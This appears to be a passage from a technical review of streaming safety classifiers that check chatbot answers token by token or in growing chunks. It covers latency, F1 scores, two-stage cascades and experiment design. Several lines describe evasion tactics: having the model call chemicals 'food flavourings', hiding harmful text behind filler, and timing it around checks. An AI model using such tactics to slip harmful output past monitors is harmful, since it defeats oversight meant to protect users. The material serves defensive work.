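The table assumes that the classifier starts again at every check. If it keeps its state between checks instead, scoring every token can take very little compute, and most of the saving from growing chunks disappears. Three systems from October and November 2026 are good examples of this.

Lenin and colleagues' HaloGuard 2.0 is a separate model with 0.8 billion parameters. Eighteen of its 24 layers carry a fixed-size memory from token to token, which is why the step time mentioned earlier is constant. On one H100, a data-centre processor, a step takes 22.2 milliseconds for a single answer and 23.7 for 64 answers at once, which works out to 0.37 milliseconds per token. Lenin and colleagues report that its average F1 of 83.6 beats the 81.0 of the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream and equals that of the best classifiers that wait for the complete answer.

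ADTGuard adds a small module that reads the internal state of the model writing the answer. For each token, the module picks the four layers that look most informative. Wei and colleagues timed it on an 8-billion-parameter model with a 1,000-token request and a 1,024-token answer. Total time rose 12.36%, from 19.32 to 21.71 seconds, and the time to the first token rose from 104 to 127 milliseconds. They ran one request at a time, with no overlap between writing and checking.

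*PGuard* also reads the writing model's internal state, but its developers built it into SGLang, the software that runs the model for many users at once. On a model with 122 billion parameters, it reduced tokens written per second by 0.8% to 2.3%. Running a second large model as the classifier instead raised the cost of serving to as much as 2.7 times the original.

All three systems have reported F1 scores on versions of the same three test sets. The *PGuard* scores are for a version attached to a 9-billion-parameter model.

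| Test set | HaloGuard 2.0 | ADTGuard | PGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.0 | 87.4 | 83.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 83.5 | 86.8 | 83.2 |
| WildGuard | 71.9 | 73.9 | 73.4 |

ADTGuard's lead is smaller than it looks, because Wei and colleagues trained a separate version for each test set, using that set's training data. All three do worst on WildGuard, where HaloGuard 2.0 misses 30% of the harmful answers. Scoring that takes little compute still produces false alarms. HaloGuard 2.0 wrongly flagged 14.3% of the harmless answers across its six test sets, which contain many sensitive topics. The 9-billion-parameter version of PGuard flagged 4.7% of answers from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

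In one experiment, changing the classifier's training labels reduced false alarms more than checking less often did. When Wei and colleagues trained the classifier ADTGuard with every token of a harmful answer labelled as harmful, it wrongly flagged 137 of 467 harmless answers at some point. They then used the classifier's own scores from earlier rounds of training to lower the labels on tokens that came before the harm appeared. False alarms fell to 38, but missed harmful answers rose from 10 to 31 out of 533.

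A developer who runs such a classifier could replace chunks with a short, constant delay. Suppose the system scores every token and always holds back the latest 15. At 80 tokens a second, the first word appears after about 0.2 seconds, almost as soon as under the example schedule. In the table's example, the reader would see no harmful tokens. The text would also arrive smoothly instead of in blocks. Growing chunks have no clear advantage over this design if harm reliably becomes recognisable within 15 tokens.

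### What cheap scoring leaves open

Harm doesn't always become recognisable that quickly. In an example from Wei and colleagues, someone asks for euphemistic ways to ridicule a person's weight. ADTGuard checks each token before release, but its score first crossed the threshold at token 105, after the reader had seen 104 tokens, including four of the taunts. If the system had held back 15 tokens, the reader would still have seen 89. Under the example schedule, the reader would have seen 70, provided the score was still above the threshold at token 150.

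How much text to hold back is therefore a separate decision from how often to score it. Lenin and colleagues point out that every harmful answer their classifier catches already contains some harmful tokens, and they advise holding back a short buffer for the most severe kinds of harm. That buffer can grow as the answer goes on, just as chunks can. Suppose harm begins at token 200 and the classifier needs 60 tokens to recognise it. With a constant delay of 15 tokens, the user sees 45 harmful tokens before the classifier catches them. If the delay has grown to 100 tokens by then, the user sees none.

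If a classifier takes little compute, a developer can score every token, stop the model at the first reliable flag, and still release the text in growing chunks. The growing schedule then no longer saves much computation, but it still protects users when the classifier is slow to recognize a problem.

HaloGuard 2.0's 0.37 milliseconds is each answer's share of a 23.7-millisecond step that scores many answers together. Each answer gets one score per step, so the classifier can score only about 42 of its tokens a second, too few for a model that writes 80. Lenin and colleagues expect a software improvement to make single-answer steps much faster. Until then, the simplest remedy is to give the classifier a small chunk of several tokens at each step. Most of a single-answer step is fixed overhead, so ten tokens should take little longer than one. *PGuard* likewise computes its score only every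 ten tokens in most of its tests, because scoring every token slowed the system without much benefit.

Many developers can't use ADTGuard or PGuard because both need access to the writing model's internal state, which a company that rents a model over the internet doesn't have. Both also require training a new module for each model. The same company may also rent its classifier and pay for each call, as with the Alibaba Cloud prices in the previous section. Scoring every token would then mean 310 charges for the example answer, compared with five for growing chunks.

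Some classifiers also reason in words before giving a verdict, and if that takes a second, they can't run after every token. These classifiers tend to be worth the wait on difficult cases. Growing chunks suit them because this method needs few calls, and most calls give the classifier a lot of text to judge.

### Sending suspicious answers to a stronger classifier

The escalation described earlier, which engineers call a two-stage system, can also save a lot of computation, because the strong classifier checks only the cases that a lightweight one flags as suspicious.

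Cunningham and colleagues built two such systems at Anthropic for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They began by replacing separate checks on requests and answers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. Attackers had evaded the separate checks by, for example, having the model call chemicals "food flavourings", which looks harmless to a classifier that reads only the answer. The exchange classifier was harder to evade but used 50% more compute.

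In their first two-stage system, the initial classifier used about a third as much compute as the strong one and sent it about 10% of traffic. Running both therefore takes about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the strong classifier on everything. The initial classifier uses more than three-quarters of that, so the way to save more is to reduce its compute.

Their final system does this with a probe like those described earlier, which adds almost no computation. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of cases to the strong classifier. The system then combined both scores, giving the probe slightly more weight.

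| System | Computation, relative to the old system | Serious attacks found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small classifier first | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is very large, although part of it comes from newer models and better software. The evidence on attacks is weaker. Testers found 13, 2, 5 and 1 serious attacks on the four systems, so the difference between the last system and the two above it in the table could easily be due to chance. The systems also protected different models.

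*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* shows that the lightweight score works well for choosing which chunks the strong model should check. In this two-stage system, the strong model examined 5.3 frames of a typical harmless video instead of 80.1, about a fifteenth as many, and harmful videos showed an average of 2.35 harmful frames. That average was 37.20 when the researchers did the same amount of checking on randomly chosen chunks, and 0.91, as mentioned earlier, when the strong model checked every chunk.

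The stronger classifier checks only the answers that the first one flags, so it can't catch harmful answers that the first one misses. In a test of jailbreaks, *PGuard* sent flagged answers to a second classifier that reasons before deciding. This raised the share of flagged answers that were harmful from 95% to 100%, but the system still caught only 86.4% of the harmful answers. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 22 harmful answers, so they are rough. On ordinary requests, the second classifier reduced the share of answers flagged from 0.215% to 0.056%.

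Growing chunks can fill part of this gap. The low-compute classifier scores every token, and a suspicious score triggers the strong classifier at once, while the current chunk stays hidden. The strong classifier also runs at some or all of the scheduled checks, even when the low-compute classifier's score is low. The next table gives the number of strong checks for 1,000 answers of 310 tokens, assuming 5.5% of answers trigger one extra check each.

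| When the strong classifier runs | Strong checks per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|
| Only after a suspicious score | 55 |
| After a suspicious score, and on the last chunk | 1,055 |
| After a suspicious score, and at all five checks in the example schedule | 5,055 |
| After a suspicious score, and every 10 tokens | 31,055 |

The second option looks like good value for many services because the last chunk is the largest, so a miss there releases the most text, and the strong classifier reads the complete answer. But it can't retract the first 150 tokens. An operator worried about harm early in an answer would have to pay for more of the scheduled checks.

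### Choosing a schedule

A developer can set the schedule from a handful of measurements:

1. Measure the model's writing speed v, the time s before it starts writing and the time g for one check. Use a busy period, because a schedule that works only on a quiet server will leave gaps.
2. Choose the longest acceptable wait w for the first words. The first chunk can have at most v(w − s − g) tokens.
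3. Using answers with a marked onset, measure how many tokens the classifier needs to recognise harm. If the first chunk is shorter than this, harm at the very start will reach the reader.
4. Let the chunks grow no faster than v/r, where r is the reading speed.
5. Cap the chunk size at the largest amount of text that one missed check may release.
6. Give the classifier the whole prefix if possible. If not, carry over at least as much text as the longest passage it needs to recognise.
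7. Run the finished schedule on harmless answers and set the threshold from the results.

The first case is a general chat assistant, where most harmful answers would be embarrassing but not dangerous. The model writes 80 tokens a second after a half-second start, and a check takes 36 milliseconds. By the earlier calculation, the first chunk can be up to 37 tokens long if the first words are to appear within a second. Thirty tokens is a sensible choice because it covers the longest median recognition delay reported earlier, which was 17 tokens.

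Doubling the chunk size works here even for someone skimming at 20 tokens a second. When the server is busy and the model slows to 20 tokens a second, doubling still works for anyone reading at up to 10 tokens a second. Capping chunks at 240 tokens limits the compute needed for long answers, and means a single miss by the classifier exposes at most about 180 words. The checks come at tokens 30, 90, 210 and 450, and then every 240 tokens.

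The second case is a service where any exposure is serious, such as an assistant for a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens. Its developers should first ask whether they need streaming. If most answers have fewer than 400 tokens, holding each of those until it is complete makes the reader wait at most five seconds while the model writes. The system can't know an answer's length in advance, but if the first chunk is 400 tokens, the classifier checks any shorter answer in full before it is displayed.

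For longer answers, suppose tests show that the classifier recognises 99% of the harm it catches within 60 tokens. The system then checks every 400 tokens and holds back the last 60 until the next check. There is little reason to make these chunks grow, because the first one already gives the classifier plenty of context, and larger ones would only increase how much text could be released when the classifier misses something harmful.

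| Setting | Chat assistant | Service where any exposure is serious |
|---|---|---|
| First chunk | 30 tokens | 400 tokens |
| Growth | Doubling | None |
| Cap | 240 tokens | 400 tokens |
| Text the classifier reads | Whole prefix | Whole prefix |
| Checked text held back | None | 60 tokens, until the answer ends |
| Classifier | Fast one, with a stronger one for suspicious cases | Strong one at every check |
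| First text, after the model starts writing | 0.41 s | 5.3 s |
| Checks, 310-token answer | 4 | 1 |
| Checks, 3,100-token answer | 16 | 8 |

The second column assumes that a strong check takes 0.3 seconds. The wait in that column is longer than the three seconds most people tolerated in the pause study described earlier, so the service should tell readers that it is checking the answer.

If the classifier can't take the whole prefix, the two services should make different compromises. HaloGuard 2.0, for instance, was trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer answers, Lenin and colleagues score one window from the start and another from the end, because an attacker could otherwise hide harmful text behind a long stretch of filler. Scoring both windows is probably enough for the chat assistant. The laboratory service would do better to limit its answers to what the classifier can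 process at once.

### A fair experiment

A test of growing chunks should vary only the schedule. Researchers could collect finished answers once and replay them under every schedule with the same classifier. If the classifier keeps its state, one pass through an answer gives a score for every prefix, and researchers can use those scores to work out what each schedule would have done.

The schedules tested should include the six in the first table and a constant delay behind every-token scoring. The most informative comparison would be between schedules with the same number of checks. For a 310-token answer, the example schedule could be compared with five equal chunks of 62 tokens, its own five chunks in reverse order, and five chunks of random sizes. These controls serve the same purpose as the random budget in the video study. Without them, a good result could be due to making five checks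 instead of 31 rather than to growing the chunks.

Each schedule needs its own threshold. Researchers should use one set of harmless answers to choose thresholds that cut off the same share of them, say 1%, under every schedule, and a second set to confirm the rate. With 1,000 answers in the second set, the uncertainty is about 0.6 percentage points either way. With 10,000, it is about 0.2, which is small enough to compare schedules properly.

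Harm should begin at the start of some harmful answers, in the middle of others and near the end of the rest, in known proportions. People should mark the sentence where the harm begins. Each harmful answer should be matched with a similar harmless one, as in Lenin and colleagues' paired test. A separate set of answers should come from attackers who know when the checks happen and can place harmful text just before or after one.

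For each schedule, the researchers would report the wait for the first words, the longest gap for an average reader, the number of classifier calls and the amount of text processed. For harmful answers, they should report the share in which any harmful text was shown as well as the average amount shown, because the average can be low even when a few cases are very bad. They should also count the harmless words lost when an answer is stopped. Since every schedule handles the same answers, they should compare the schedules answer by answer, which removes most of the noise from some answers being harder than others.

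In *ADTGuard*, Wei and colleagues measured delay on a working system by keeping every check running but letting the model finish even after an alarm, so the guarded and unguarded versions wrote identical text. They also ran each pair on the same processor. A similar test of growing chunks would also need many simultaneous users, since queues at the classifier could delay the early chunks most.

The experiment should use at least two classifiers, one that scores every token and one trained only on complete answers. Growing chunks should help the second much more. If growing chunks reduce the amount of harmful text shown, compared with equal chunks at the same number of checks and the same false-alarm rate, growth itself improves safety. If the amount is about the same, growing chunks still start faster. If scoring every token and displaying the text after a constant delay does better than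 both, developers who can run a classifier on every token have little reason to use chunks.
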